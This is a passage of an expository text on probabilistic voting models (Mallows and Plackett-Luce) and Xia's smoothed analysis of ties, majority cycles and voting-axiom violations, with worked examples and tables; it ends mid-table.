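The models also give different chances of coming last. Under Mallows with φ = 0.5, these are the chances of coming first in reverse order, with 4/7 for the pizzeria, 2/7 for the noodle bar and 1/7 for the café. Under Plackett-Luce they are 0.610, 0.286 and 0.105. Using Luce's axiom to fill a ranking from the worst alternative upwards therefore gives a different model from filling it from the best downwards. Marden proves that the two directions agree only when all alternatives are equally preferred.

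The Plackett-Luce model has no parameter that plays quite the role of φ. Equal weights give impartial culture, and very unequal weights make one ranking nearly certain. For example, with weights 10,000, 100 and 1, the ranking 1, 2, 3 has probability 0.98. But with weights 100, 1 and 1, item 1 is almost certain to come first while the other two are equally likely to come second, and a single φ cannot produce this combination. The overall noise can still be adjusted by multiplying the Gumbel noise by s, which has the same effect as raising every weight to the power 1/s. A larger s moves the distribution towards uniform without changing the order of the weights.

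### What happens at zero weight

The formula still works when exactly one alternative has zero weight. That alternative always comes last, and the others follow the usual rule. In the Gumbel account, the zero-weight alternative has a utility of minus infinity.

Two zero weights are a different matter. With weights 1, 0 and 0, the café always comes first, and the probability that the noodle bar comes second is then 0/(0 + 0), which has no value. We might hope to fill the gap by taking a limit, but the limit depends on how the weights approach zero:

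| δ | P(123) with weights 1−3δ, 2δ, δ | P(123) with weights 1−2δ, δ, δ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.467 | 0.400 |
| 0.01 | 0.647 | 0.490 |
| 0.001 | 0.665 | 0.499 |
| Limit | 2/3 | 1/2 |

Both sets of weights approach (1, 0, 0). Along the first path, the noodle bar keeps twice the weight of the pizzeria, so the limiting distribution gives 2/3 to the ranking 1, 2, 3 and 1/3 to 1, 3, 2. Along the second path, the two weights are equal, and each ranking gets 1/2. Other paths produce every other split between these two rankings, so no value we assign at (1, 0, 0) can make the formula continuous there. Two voters with almost identical weights can have very different distributions, because the probabilities depend on ratios of weights, and the ratio of two tiny weights can be any positive number.

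Luce's axiom also does not determine how often the noodle bar beats the pizzeria once the café is gone. Its second part lets us drop an alternative only when it competes with one that always beats it.

Sturmfels and Welker describe the general pattern using algebraic geometry. The map from weights to distributions is a "blow-up", which replaces each problematic point with the set of directions from which one can approach it. For non-negative weights, these are exactly the points with two or more zeros. At (1, 0, 0), each direction is a ratio of the two vanishing weights, and the possible ratios correspond to the line segment between the rankings 1, 2, 3 and 1, 3, 2 in the simplex.

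The Mallows model avoids this problem because, for a fixed central ranking, its distribution changes continuously all the way down to φ = 0.

### A floor under the weights

Xia first defines the Plackett-Luce model with weights anywhere from 0 to 1, which formally includes points where the formula breaks down. He then restricts the weights so that they sum to 1 and each is at least a fixed positive number, w_min. This minimum is the same for every alternative, so relabelling the alternatives always gives weights that are still allowed, a property Xia calls neutrality.

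The m weights sum to 1, so w_min can be at most 1/m. If w_min = 1/m, all weights are equal and the model is impartial culture. A smaller w_min still limits how large any weight can be, because the other m − 1 weights must each be at least w_min. With three alternatives and w_min = 0.1, no weight can exceed 0.8, so the probability that a voter prefers one given alternative to another is at most 0.8/(0.8 + 0.1) = 8/9.

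To find the minimum probability of a ranking, look at the factors of the formula one at a time. When the voter has already picked i alternatives, the next factor is the weight of the next pick divided by the total weight that remains. The numerator is at least w_min. The i alternatives already picked have a combined weight of at least i·w_min, so the denominator is at most 1 − i·w_min. Multiplying the m − 1 factors, for i from 0 to m − 2, shows that no ranking can have a probability below

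ε = w_min^(m−1) / [1 × (1 − w_min) × (1 − 2w_min) × … × (1 − (m−2)w_min)].

This value is attained when m − 1 alternatives have weight w_min, the other has all the remaining weight, and the ranking puts that heavy alternative last. Every factor is then as small as it can be.

When w_min = 1/m, the factor for step i is (1/m)/(1 − i/m) = 1/(m − i). The product of these factors is 1/(m × (m−1) × … × 2) = 1/m!, which matches the probability of every ranking under impartial culture.

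For three alternatives and w_min = 1/7, the formula gives a minimum ranking probability of (1/49)/(6/7) = 1/42. With weights 5/7, 1/7 and 1/7, the rankings 2, 3, 1 and 3, 2, 1 each have this probability. The weights 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7 are also all at least 1/7, but their least likely ranking has probability 1/21, twice the minimum.

A positive lower bound on the weights therefore implies a positive lower bound on the probability of every ranking. The converse also holds for a fixed number of alternatives, m. An alternative's weight is the total probability of the (m−1)! rankings that put it first, so if every ranking has probability at least ε, every weight is at least (m−1)! × ε.

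As with Mallows, the guarantee weakens as the number of alternatives grows. With ten alternatives and w_min = 0.05, half its largest possible value, the minimum probability is about 1 in 60 billion, compared with 1 in 3.6 million under impartial culture. The exponent of w_min in the formula grows in proportion to m, more slowly than the exponent of φ in the Mallows minimum, which grows with m². But w_min cannot exceed 1/m, so it has to shrink as alternatives are added.

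*The Smoothed Complexity of Computing Kemeny and Slater Rankings* (Xia and Zheng, 2020) studies what happens as the number of alternatives, m, grows, but its Plackett-Luce condition uses the same lower bound, w_min, on the weights for every m. Since the weights sum to 1, the condition taken literally allows no weights once m exceeds 1/w_min. With a lower bound of 0.1, for example, no weights satisfy it when there are eleven or more alternatives. Results for growing m need either a lower bound that falls as m grows or a limit on the ratio between the largest and smallest weights, which can stay the same for every m.

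## Why must the models be strictly positive and closed?

Xia's theorems need a fixed minimum for φ or the weights because an imaginary adversary chooses how noisy each voter is. Without a minimum, the adversary could choose voters with no noise and produce any tie or cycle.

### An adversary chooses, then voters draw

Xia's method is a form of smoothed analysis. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng developed it to explain why the simplex algorithm, a standard way of solving optimisation problems, is usually fast even though some contrived inputs make it very slow. Looking only at the worst input is too pessimistic, while averaging over random inputs requires a distribution that may be unrealistic. Spielman and Teng combine the two approaches by letting an adversary pick the worst input, adding a little random noise to it, and averaging the running time over the noise.

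In the voting version, the adversary has an admissible set Π of distributions over rankings. The adversary knows the number of voters and the event in question, such as a tie, and gives each voter a distribution from Π. Each voter then draws a ranking from their own distribution, independently of the others. The smoothed likelihood of a bad event is the highest probability that the adversary can reach:

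sup Pr(the event occurs), over all choices of π_1, …, π_n from Π.

Here sup stands for supremum, the smallest number that no choice exceeds. It equals the maximum if some choice attains it.

*The Smoothed Satisfaction of Voting Axioms* (Xia, 2021) has an example in which Π contains only two distributions, π_1 and π_2. π_1 gives probability 1/4 to each of the rankings 123 and 132 and 1/8 to each of the other four. π_2 gives 3/8 to 231 and 1/8 to each of the other five. Suppose there are two voters, the adversary assigns one of these distributions to each, and the event is a pairwise tie between 1 and 2, which occurs when the voters disagree about them. A voter with π_1 ranks 1 above 2 with probability 5/8, and a voter with π_2 does so with probability 3/8. If both voters have the same distribution, they disagree with probability 2 × 5/8 × 3/8 = 15/32. If they have different distributions,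 they disagree with probability (5/8)² + (3/8)² = 17/32. The adversary therefore gives them different distributions, and the smoothed likelihood of a tie is 17/32.

The adversary's power depends on Π. If Π contains only the uniform distribution, the adversary has no choice to make, and smoothed analysis reduces to impartial culture. If Π contains the m! distributions that each make one ranking certain, the adversary can choose every ranking in the profile, and smoothed analysis becomes worst-case analysis.

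Other researchers use slightly different versions. In Flanigan and colleagues' model, the adversary picks a starting profile, and every ranking in it receives noise of the same shape. Xia's adversary can also vary the shape, for example by giving one voter φ = 0.2 and another φ = 0.9. In *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, the adversary picks the voters' utilities, and adding Gumbel noise to them produces Plackett-Luce rankings. That paper evaluates the winner by the original utilities, whereas Xia studies whether the noisy votes contain a tie or a cycle. Xia calls his model "semi-random" in later papers.

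### Two conditions on the admissible set

The set Π is strictly positive if there is a number ε > 0 such that π(r) ≥ ε for every distribution π in Π and every ranking r. The same ε has to work for all the distributions. If each distribution only had to give every ranking some positive probability, the smallest of these probabilities could get arbitrarily close to zero across Π.

The set Π is closed if, whenever a sequence of distributions in Π converges, its limit is also in Π.

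The set of distributions must be closed, and a closed range of parameters does not guarantee this. For example, if we write the Mallows model with λ = −ln φ, the range λ ≥ 0 is closed. But as λ grows, the distributions converge to one that makes the central ranking certain, and no finite λ produces that distribution. Plackett-Luce weights from 0 to 1 form a closed and bounded range, but it includes points with two zero weights, where the formula can give 0/0.

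A model's set of distributions is closed if its parameter range is closed and bounded and its probability formula is continuous on that range. Mallows with φ between φ_min and 1 meets these conditions, since there are finitely many central rankings and the formula is continuous in φ. Plackett-Luce with weights of at least w_min also meets them, because its denominators are never smaller than w_min. Both models are also strictly positive, by the minimum-probability formulas given earlier.

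Small changes in the range of φ can break either condition:

| Allowed Mallows distributions | Strictly positive? | Closed? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any central ranking, φ in [0, 1] | No: at φ = 0 all rankings but one have probability 0 | Yes |
| Any central ranking, φ in (0, 1] | No: every ranking is possible, but there is no common ε | No: the noiseless distributions are missing |
| Any central ranking, φ in [φ_min, 1] | Yes | Yes |
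| One fixed central ranking, φ in [φ_min, 1) | Yes | No: the uniform distribution is missing |

If Π is closed and each of its distributions gives every ranking a positive probability, then Π is automatically strictly positive. The smallest probability that a distribution gives to any ranking varies continuously across the simplex, so it attains a minimum on Π, which is closed and bounded. Some distribution in Π attains this minimum, so it is positive and can serve as ε. This argument fails when φ ranges over (0, 1], because the resulting set is not closed.

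### The main lemma

Xia's theorems rest on a lemma about events that we can describe by linear equations and inequalities. Let x_123 be the number of voters with the ranking 1, 2, 3, and so on. There is a cycle in which 1 beats 2, 2 beats 3 and 3 beats 1 exactly when

x_213 + x_231 + x_321 − x_123 − x_132 − x_312 < 0,

x_132 + x_312 + x_321 − x_123 − x_213 − x_231 < 0,

x_123 + x_132 + x_213 − x_231 − x_312 − x_321 < 0.

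For a tie between 1 and 2, we need only the first line, with an equals sign in place of "<".

The lemma covers any event of the form E·x = 0 and S·x < 0, where x is the histogram and E and S are matrices of integers. Each row must sum to zero, as in the example above, so E·x and S·x are both zero when all rankings are equally common.

Let H be the set of all x that satisfy the equations and inequalities, and let H₀ be the larger set we get by relaxing each "<" to "≤". The lemma also uses the convex hull of Π, written CH(Π), which contains every weighted average of distributions in Π. The hull matters because the expected histogram, divided by the number of voters, is the average of the voters' distributions. In the example with π_1 and π_2, neither distribution has 1 and 2 tied, but their average does. The adversary can produce that average by giving each distribution to half the voters.

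Suppose Π is strictly positive and closed, and the number of alternatives is fixed. Whatever the adversary does, the probability of the event is then

- 0, if H is empty;
- at most exp(−Ω(n)), if H is not empty but H₀ and CH(Π) have no point in common;
- at most O(n^(−rank(E)/2)), if H is not empty and H₀ and CH(Π) have a point in common.

The notation exp(−Ω(n)) means the probability falls at least as fast as e^(−cn) for some positive constant c, and O(…) means "at most a constant times …". The rank of E, written rank(E), is the number of independent equations.

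In words, an event with contradictory requirements never happens. If no average of allowed distributions meets even the relaxed requirements, the event becomes exponentially rare as voters are added. If some average does meet them, the adversary can aim at it. The probability then falls only as a power of n, with a factor of 1/√n for each independent equation. These are the rates for some events with three alternatives when the hull contains the uniform distribution:

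| Event | Independent equations | Highest probability the adversary can reach |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Majority cycle | 0 | Constant |
| 1 and 2 tie in the pairwise vote | 1 | Order of 1/√n |
| 1 and 2 tie both in the pairwise vote and as Borda winners, and each beats 3 | 2 | Order of 1/n |
| Swapping the names of 1 and 2 leaves the histogram unchanged | 3 | Order of 1/n^1.5 |

A cycle involves no equations, so its bound does not shrink. Strict positivity and closedness ensure that the lemma gives the correct rate, but they do not by themselves make cycles rare.

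Xia also proves that the adversary can match these bounds up to constants for infinitely many n. This cannot hold for every n, because an odd number of voters never splits evenly between two alternatives. *How Likely Are Large Elections Tied?* (Xia, 2020) removes this gap by checking, for each n separately, whether the event occurs for any histogram of n votes. Its theorem also drops the requirement that each row add up to zero and covers an adversary who tries to make the event as unlikely as possible.

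One example in that paper has two outcomes and two distributions, (1/3, 2/3) and (1/2, 1/2). The event of interest is that the first outcome gets at least half the votes. An adversary who favours the event can keep its probability above a positive constant by giving every voter (1/2, 1/2), while one who opposes it can make the probability fall exponentially in the number of voters by giving every voter (1/3, 2/3). If we replace (1/3, 2/3) with (2/3, 1/3), every average of the two distributions gives the first outcome probability at least 1/2, so even the opposing adversary cannot push the event's probability towards zero.

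These results are useful in practice because they turn a question about probabilities into one about geometry. When the hull has finitely many corners, a linear program can check whether it intersects the relaxed event. *A Linear Theory of Multi-Winner Voting* (Xia, 2025) applies the same approach to elections in which voters approve candidates for a committee.

### How the proof uses the two conditions

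The exponential bound covers the case where H₀ and the convex hull of Π have no point in common. Π is compact because it is closed and lies in the simplex, which is bounded. Its convex hull is therefore also compact, since the space is finite-dimensional. H₀ is closed and convex and does not meet the hull, so the two sets are a positive distance apart. That is, for some g > 0, every point of H₀ differs from every point of the hull by more than g in at least one coordinate.

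All the equations and inequalities have zero on the right-hand side, so dividing a histogram by n does not affect whether it satisfies them. The event can therefore occur only if some ranking's share of the votes differs from its expected share by more than g. The number of voters with a given ranking is a sum of n independent variables that each equal 0 or 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that their share is off by more than g is at most 2exp(−2g²n). Adding this up over all m! rankings gives

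Pr(the event occurs) ≤ 2 × m! × exp(−2g²n).

Suppose there are two alternatives and every voter prefers alternative 1 with a probability between 0.6 and 0.9. A tie requires a share of 0.5, so we can use g = 0.1. With 1,000 voters, the probability of a tie is at most 4e^(−20), or about 8 in a billion. The adversary chooses each voter's distribution but cannot change g, which depends only on Π and the event.

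Xia's version of this bound has ε in the exponent, but the standard form of Hoeffding's inequality gives a bound without it. This part of the proof therefore requires closedness but not strict positivity.

The polynomial bound, by contrast, requires strict positivity but not closedness. Under strict positivity, every voter puts 1 above 2 with probability between ε and 1 − ε, so each vote contributes a variance of at least ε(1−ε). The number of voters who put 1 above 2 therefore has a standard deviation of at least √(nε(1−ε)), and its probability is spread over a range of whole numbers whose width is of order √n. A tie between 1 and 2 requires this number to be exactly n/2. The Berry-Esseen theorem, which limits how far a sum of independent variables can be from a normal distribution, shows that no single number has probability above C/√n, for a constant C that depends on ε. This is called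 an anti-concentration bound because it limits the probability that a sum hits any particular value, whereas Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that it is far from its mean.

Several equations at once are harder to handle. The counts of different rankings are not independent, since they add up to n. The usual multivariate central limit theorems have errors of order 1/√n, which are larger than the probabilities Xia wants to bound.

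He solves this by splitting the rankings into two groups, A and B. Group A has rank(E) + 1 rankings, chosen so that the equations and the total n fix all the counts in A once the counts in B are known. He then describes each voter as first drawing a group and then drawing a ranking from it. Once we know which voters are in which group, the counts in A are independent of the counts in B.

Strict positivity ensures that at least 0.9εn voters fall in group A, except with exponentially small probability, and that each of them still has a probability of at least ε of drawing any given ranking in the group. The counts in A must equal one exact list of values. By induction, each ranking after the first contributes a factor of order 1/√n to the probability of this, which gives n^(−rank(E)/2) in total.

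Strict positivity also ensures that the probability of an event cannot decay faster than exponentially in the number of voters n, as long as the event remains possible. Every vote has probability at least ε, so every profile of n votes has probability at least ε^n. If the event occurs in at least one such profile, its probability is therefore at least ε^n, which equals e^(−n ln(1/ε)).

To show that the polynomial bound is tight, Xia lets the adversary aim the expected histogram at a point that meets the relaxed requirements. There are q = m! rankings. About n^((q−1)/2) histograms are within a distance of order √n of the expected one, and each has a probability of order n^(−(q−1)/2). Each independent equation reduces the number of suitable histograms by a factor of about √n, so their total probability is of order n^(−rank(E)/2). The strict inequalities reduce this probability by only a constant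 factor, because a shift of order √n is enough to satisfy them.

### Dropping strict positivity

If we allow φ = 0 in the Mallows model, with any central ranking, the set of distributions is still closed, but the adversary can choose every vote. When the number of voters n is even, the adversary can give half of them the ranking 1, 2, 3 and the other half 2, 1, 3, so that 1 and 2 tie with probability 1. Under strict positivity, this probability would be at most of order 1/√n. *Semi-Random Impossibilities of Condorcet Criterion* (Xia, 2021) notes that when φ = 0 is allowed, the analysis "degenerates to worst-case analysis".

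Without noise, the votes have no variance, so the anti-concentration step fails. The lower bound ε^n also fails. If every voter always returns the ranking 1, 2, 3, a tie has probability 0, even though profiles with ties exist.

It does not help to exclude only φ = 0 and allow every positive value. The adversary knows how many voters there are and can choose φ accordingly. In repeated insertion, each new alternative stays at the bottom of the list with a probability of at least 1 − φ. The first alternative has nowhere else to go, so a whole vote equals its central ranking with a probability of at least (1−φ)^(m−1). All n votes equal their central rankings with a probability of at least

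(1−φ)^(n(m−1)) ≥ 1 − n(m−1)φ.

If the adversary sets φ = δ/(n(m−1)), the right-hand side is 1 − δ. For three alternatives, a million voters and δ = 0.01, φ is 0.000000005, and all million votes are as the adversary intended with probability at least 99%. Since δ can be arbitrarily small, the smoothed likelihood of a tie is 1 for every even number of voters, just as when φ = 0 is allowed. In the Plackett-Luce model, the adversary can do the same with weights in the proportions 1, t and t², where t is tiny.

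Ties still become rare for any fixed φ above zero, but problems arise when φ can shrink as the number of voters grows. Flanigan and colleagues avoid this by fixing a value of φ, letting the noise level be anything from φ to 1, and allowing the rate of convergence to depend on φ. They assume that every ranking has positive probability at each positive φ and that the minimum probability never falls as φ rises. Every noise level from φ to 1 therefore gives each ranking at least the minimum probability at φ, so the set is strictly positive. As in the perturbed culture, no single number of voters suffices for every φ.

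Strict positivity is sufficient for the lemma, but a weaker condition is often enough for a particular event. Suppose every voter reports either 1, 2, 3 or 2, 1, 3, each with probability at least 0.1. Strict positivity fails because the other four rankings are impossible. But whether a voter puts 1 above 2 still varies, so the probability of a tie between 1 and 2 is still at most of order 1/√n. Not every voter has to be noisy, either. If half the electorate votes without noise and the other half meets the condition, the noisy half provides enough variance for the same bound. Strict positivity guarantees enough variance for every event the lemma covers, so we don't have to check each event separately.

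An adversary who acts after the votes are drawn can undo the noise. *The Impact of a Coalition* (Xia, 2022) studies how likely it is that a group of voters can change the result of an election. It adds a second adversary, who sees the votes and may then change up to a share ψ of them. For any fixed ψ above zero, the probability that the group can change the result is zero, exponentially small or constant, and the polynomially small case that exists without this adversary no longer occurs. With n voters, random noise moves vote counts by about √n, while the second adversary can move them by ψn, which is much larger when n is large.

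Strict positivity also doesn't require any more noise than ε. Flanigan and colleagues prove that, for any chosen distance, a small enough φ almost certainly keeps the noisy histogram within that distance of the adversary's starting profile. This noise is enough to break an exact tie. But if all similar profiles have the same defect, the noisy profile almost certainly has it too, and adding voters makes this more certain.

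### Dropping closedness

Suppose there are two alternatives, and each voter prefers 1 with a probability p that the adversary picks from (1/2, 0.9]. This is the Mallows model with central ranking 1 ≻ 2 and φ in [1/9, 1). The set is strictly positive, with ε = 0.1, but it is not closed because p = 1/2 is missing. No allowed p, or average of allowed values, gives an expected tie. If we applied the lemma despite the missing point, it would imply that ties become exponentially rare.

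The prediction is wrong because the adversary can set p = 1/2 + 1/n. Alternative 1 then has an expected lead of just two votes, however large the electorate, while chance moves the lead by about √n votes. If n is even and all voters have the same p, the probability of a tie is approximately

√(2/(πn)) × (4p(1−p))^(n/2).

For p = 1/2 + 1/n, the second factor is (1 − 4/n²)^(n/2), which approaches 1 as n grows. The probability of a tie therefore falls only like 1/√n. For any fixed p above one half, the second factor falls exponentially:

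| Voters n | Probability of a tie, p = 1/2 + 1/n | Probability of a tie, p = 0.6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.078 | 0.010 |
| 1,000 | 0.025 | 3 in 10^11 |
| 10,000 | 0.008 | 2 in 10^91 |

The proof fails at the gap g. The interval (1/2, 0.9] excludes 1/2 but contains points arbitrarily close to it, so the distance between the interval and 1/2 is zero. Each allowed p has its own exponential rate, but these rates have no positive lower bound.

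The lemma becomes correct again if we close the interval, either at 1/2 or at a point above it. If we add p = 1/2, the hull meets the event, and the lemma gives the true rate of 1/√n. If we require p to be at least 0.51, the hull stays away from the event, and ties become exponentially rare, but slowly. At p = 0.51, the second factor is still 0.14 with 10,000 voters, and it reaches 2 in a billion only with 100,000.

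The failure is larger with three alternatives. If every voter has the central ranking 1, 2, 3 and φ ranges over [φ_min, 1), then under each allowed distribution a majority is expected to put 1 above 2, 2 above 3 and 1 above 3. The same holds for every average of these distributions, because they all favour the same order. No allowed distribution has a cycle or even a tie, so applying the lemma carelessly would again lead to the conclusion that decay is exponential.

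The adversary can choose φ = 1 − 1/n, where n is the number of voters. The expected margins are then about 0.5 votes for 1 over 2, 0.5 for 2 over 3 and 0.83 for 1 over 3, whether there are a thousand voters or a million. With a million voters, chance shifts each margin by about 1,000 votes, so the expected leads have almost no effect. As n grows, the probability of a cycle approaches about 8.8%, its value under impartial culture.

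This example needs a fixed central ranking. If the adversary can choose any central ranking, averaging the Mallows distributions over all m! rankings gives the uniform distribution, even for φ below 1. The hull therefore contains the uniform distribution, which is the only limit missing from Π. This makes the hull compact, so the lemma gives the right answer even though Π is not closed.

If Π is not closed, we can close it by adding the missing limits. The enlarged set is still strictly positive, because if every distribution in Π gives each ranking a probability of at least ε, so do the limits. The supremum also stays the same. For a fixed number of voters, the probability of an event changes continuously with the voters' distributions, so the adversary could already get as close as desired to any probability the limits allow. The lemma then applies to the enlarged set.

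Strict positivity can be restored only by removing the distributions in Π that make some rankings impossible or almost impossible, and this does reduce the adversary's power. Xia says that the two conditions together keep smoothed analysis sufficiently different from worst-case analysis, but strict positivity alone is enough. If every ranking has a probability of at least ε, none can have a probability above 1 − (m!−1)ε, so the adversary has only an exponentially small probability of producing any particular profile.

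## What has been proved under these conditions?

Xia proved that when the admissible set Π is strictly positive and closed, the probability of a majority cycle either becomes exponentially small in the number of voters n or stays above a positive constant. This theorem, like most of those below, fixes the number of alternatives m and lets n grow.

### Majority cycles

The outcome depends on whether the convex hull of Π contains a distribution with a weak cycle, in which each of three or more alternatives beats or ties the next, and the last beats or ties the first. Ties count because chance can break them either way. Suppose the adversary can arrange for 1 to beat 3 in expectation, and for 3 to tie 2 and 2 to tie 1. In a large electorate, 1 almost certainly beats 3, and the probability that noise completes the cycle by putting 3 over 2 and 2 over 1 does not shrink as the electorate grows.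 But if 1 and 2 tie and both beat 3, breaking the tie either way creates no cycle.

If, for example, every voter has the central ranking 1, 2, 3 and φ lies between 0.1 and 0.9, every average of the allowed distributions favours the same order, so the probability of a majority cycle falls exponentially as the number of voters grows. This matters for Arrow's theorem, in which Kenneth Arrow proved that no way of combining rankings of three or more alternatives always meets a short list of reasonable requirements. Majority voting can fail only one of them, transitivity, so with many voters it almost always meets them all under these conditions.

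The Mallows model with all central rankings allowed belongs to the other case, because its hull contains the uniform distribution, under which every pair ties. Plackett-Luce with a lower bound on the weights does too, because the adversary can get the uniform distribution by averaging over all permutations of the weights.

The adversary can do better than aim at the uniform distribution. Suppose a third of the voters have the central ranking 1, 2, 3, a third 2, 3, 1 and a third 3, 1, 2, all with φ = 0.5. The average probability that a voter puts 1 above 2 is (2/3 + 5/21 + 2/3)/3 = 11/21, and by symmetry the same holds for 2 above 3 and 3 above 1. With 10,000 voters, each expected margin is about 476 votes, with a standard deviation of about 90, so a cycle is almost certain. This works for any φ below 1, although the margins shrink as φ rises. A lower bound on φ therefore does not rule out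 Condorcet's paradox in the Mallows model.

### Treating voters and alternatives equally

A voting rule is anonymous if it ignores who cast which vote, and neutral if relabelling the alternatives relabels the winner in the same way. No rule with both properties can always choose a single winner, because some profiles are too symmetric. For example, take the three votes 1, 2, 3; 2, 3, 1; and 3, 1, 2. Renaming 1 as 2, 2 as 3 and 3 as 1 gives the same three rankings, so an anonymous rule must keep the same winner, even though neutrality requires the winner to change. In general, this conflict arises when, for every alternative, some relabelling moves that alternative but leaves the histogram unchanged.

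Such profiles are rare because many rankings must have equal counts. Suppose a group of l relabellings, including the one that changes nothing, preserves the histogram. The m! rankings then fall into sets of l, with equal counts within each set, which imposes m!(l−1)/l independent equations. By the main lemma, each equation contributes a factor of 1/√n.

Xia worked out the smallest possible l. It is 2 when m is even, since swapping the alternatives in pairs moves all of them. For odd m it is 3 if 3 divides m, 5 if 5 divides m but 3 does not, and 6 otherwise. If the hull contains the uniform distribution, this fixes the best rate that any rule can guarantee:

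| Alternatives m | Smallest l | Equations | Best possible rate | Rate with Xia's tie-breaker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | n^(−2) | n^(−1.5) |
| 4 | 2 | 12 | n^(−6) | n^(−6) |
| 5 | 5 | 96 | n^(−48) | n^(−30) |
| 6 | 2 | 360 | n^(−180) | n^(−180) |

If no distribution in the hull has a symmetry of this kind, the conflict vanishes exponentially.

Ordinary tie-breaking violates anonymity or neutrality far more often. Breaking ties by a fixed order of the alternatives violates neutrality, and breaking them by one designated voter's ranking violates anonymity. Under scoring rules such as plurality and Borda, ties and these violations both occur with probability of order n^(−1/2).

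The last column of the table covers Xia's tie-breaker, which uses the "most popular singleton ranking". A ranking is a singleton if no other ranking has the same number of votes. The method elects whichever tied alternative is highest in the singleton with the most votes. Suppose 16 voters cast the rankings 123 and 213 four times each, 132 and 231 twice each, 312 three times and 321 once. Under plurality, 1 and 2 tie with six first places each. The singletons are 312 and 321, and the more popular one, 312, puts 1 above 2, so 1 wins.

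This treats all voters and all alternatives equally, because the counts don't depend on who cast which vote, and relabelling the alternatives relabels the singleton in the same way. The method fails only if every count occurs at least twice. This requires at least m!/2 equations between counts, so its probability is at most of order n^(−m!/4).

The huge exponents are misleading when there are many alternatives, because they describe electorates with many more than m! voters. With ten alternatives and 1,000 voters under impartial culture, there is an 87% chance that no two voters submit the same ranking. Each ranking's count is then 0 or 1, there is no singleton, and a backup method has to break any tie.

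### How often do elections tie?

In his paper on tied elections, Xia sharpened the main lemma to give the exact order of magnitude for every n. His theorem covers any event of the form A·x ≤ b, where x is the histogram and A is a matrix of integers. Strict inequalities fit this form because votes are whole numbers, so "1 has fewer votes than 2" means 1 has at least one vote fewer. The solutions form a polyhedron, a region with flat sides. Replacing b with zeros gives a cone C, which is what the polyhedron looks like from far away.

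Let q be the number of possible votes, here m!. If Π is strictly positive and closed, the highest probability that the adversary can reach is

- 0, if no histogram of n votes satisfies the inequalities;
- exponentially small, if some histogram does but C does not meet the convex hull of Π;
- of order n^((dim C − q)/2), if some histogram does and C meets the hull.

An adversary trying to prevent the event can make it exponentially unlikely whenever part of the hull lies outside C. If the whole hull lies inside C, the adversary cannot make the probability lower than the power of n in the last case.

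A k-way tie under a scoring rule requires k alternatives to have equal scores. This imposes k − 1 equations, each of which lowers the dimension of C by one, so the probability under impartial culture is of order n^(−(k−1)/2). With three alternatives and 9,999 voters, the probability of a tie for first place under plurality is about 0.7% for a two-way tie and 0.008% for a three-way tie. Xia mentions an Alabama law that requires the sheriff to draw lots when "the two highest candidates" tie but does not cover three-way ties. Given these figures, the omission should rarely matter in a large election.

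The theorem also covers rules for which the rates under impartial culture had been an open question since 2001:

| Rule | How it works | Probability of a k-way tie |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plurality, Borda, veto | Adds up points | Order n^(−(k−1)/2), or 0 if n makes such a tie impossible |
| Single transferable vote | Repeatedly removes the alternative with the fewest first places | The same |
| Minimax | Minimises the largest pairwise opposition | Order n^(−(k−1)/2) |
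| Ranked pairs | Accepts majorities from largest to smallest, skipping any that would complete a cycle | Order n^(−1/2) for k = 2; only bounds for larger k |
| Copeland | Counts pairwise wins, with a fixed fraction of a point for a tie | Constant if k is odd or at most m − 2; otherwise 0 or a negative power of n |

Copeland is unusual because it ignores the size of each majority. In a three-alternative cycle, each alternative has one win and all three tie, so in large electorates three-way ties are about as common as cycles.

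### What the Condorcet criterion costs

The Condorcet criterion requires a rule to elect the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. Participation requires that no voter can get a better result by not voting. With four or more alternatives and at least 12 voters, no rule satisfies both. With three or more alternatives, no rule satisfies both the Condorcet criterion and strategy-proofness, which requires that no voter can gain by misreporting their ranking.

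Xia proved a lower bound on how rare noise can make these conflicts. Suppose Π is strictly positive and closed and its hull contains the uniform distribution. Then under any voting rule, the adversary can choose distributions such that, with probability of order at least B/√n, either the Condorcet criterion fails or some group of up to B voters can gain by abstaining. The same bound holds with misreporting in place of abstaining. It applies for B up to √n, where the probability no longer shrinks as n grows. In an electorate of a million, √n is 1,000 voters, or 0.1% of the total.

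With three alternatives, a short argument shows that a rule either violates the Condorcet criterion or sometimes lets a group of B voters gain by misreporting. Suppose 1 beats 2, 2 beats 3 and 3 beats 1, each by at most √n votes, and the rule elects 1. Voters with the ranking 2, 3, 1 then switch to 3, 2, 1 in groups of B. After about √n voters have switched, 3 beats both rivals, so the rule violates the Condorcet criterion if it still elects 1. Otherwise, some group's switch made the rule stop electing 1, and that group gained because its members rank 1 last. The same argument works, with different switches, if the rule first elects 2 or 3.

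So every such path of roughly √n/B steps contains at least one violation. Xia shows that no profile lies on too many of these paths, so the fraction of profiles near the uniform distribution that are violations is at least of order B/√n. The adversary can choose vote distributions that center the electorate's profile in this region, and strict positivity spreads the votes widely enough to reach the violations.

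For impartial culture, an earlier result by Mossel and Racz showed that a rule far from a dictatorship is open to manipulation with probability at least of order n^(−67). Xia's lower bound, of order 1/√n, is much higher, but it covers only rules that satisfy the Condorcet criterion. Copeland, minimax and ranked pairs already match it for misreporting and for abstention by a single voter, so designing a better rule would gain little. Whether 1/√n is small enough depends on the consequences of a violation. If each violation leads to a new election whose cost is proportional to n, the expected cost still grows like √n.

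### When noise does not help

Small noise cannot remove a defect that all similar profiles share. For example, 40% of voters might start with the ranking 1, 2, 3, another 35% with 3, 2, 1, and the remaining 25% with 2, 1, 3. Alternative 1 then wins under plurality, but 2 is the Condorcet winner. With Mallows noise at φ = 0.1, the expected first-place shares are 38.6% for 1, 32.1% for 3 and 29.3% for 2. Alternative 2 is still expected to beat 1 by 58% to 42% and 3 by 64% to 36%. Plurality therefore almost certainly fails the Condorcet criterion in a large electorate of this kind.

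Raising φ to 0.5 fixes this example, because alternative 2 then narrowly wins under plurality as well. But the adversary can change the starting shares to 44%, 41% and 15%. At φ = 0.5, alternative 1 has the most first places (35%), but alternative 2 beats it by 52% to 48% and also beats alternative 3.

Flanigan and colleagues turn this into a general test. If every profile within distance r of some starting profile is a counterexample, a small enough φ leaves the noisy profile a counterexample with probability at least 1 − exp(−r²n/2). Distance here means the sum of the absolute differences between the shares of each ranking. They use the test to show that the following failures survive small noise:

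| Axiom | Requirement | Rules that keep failing |
| --- | --- | --- |
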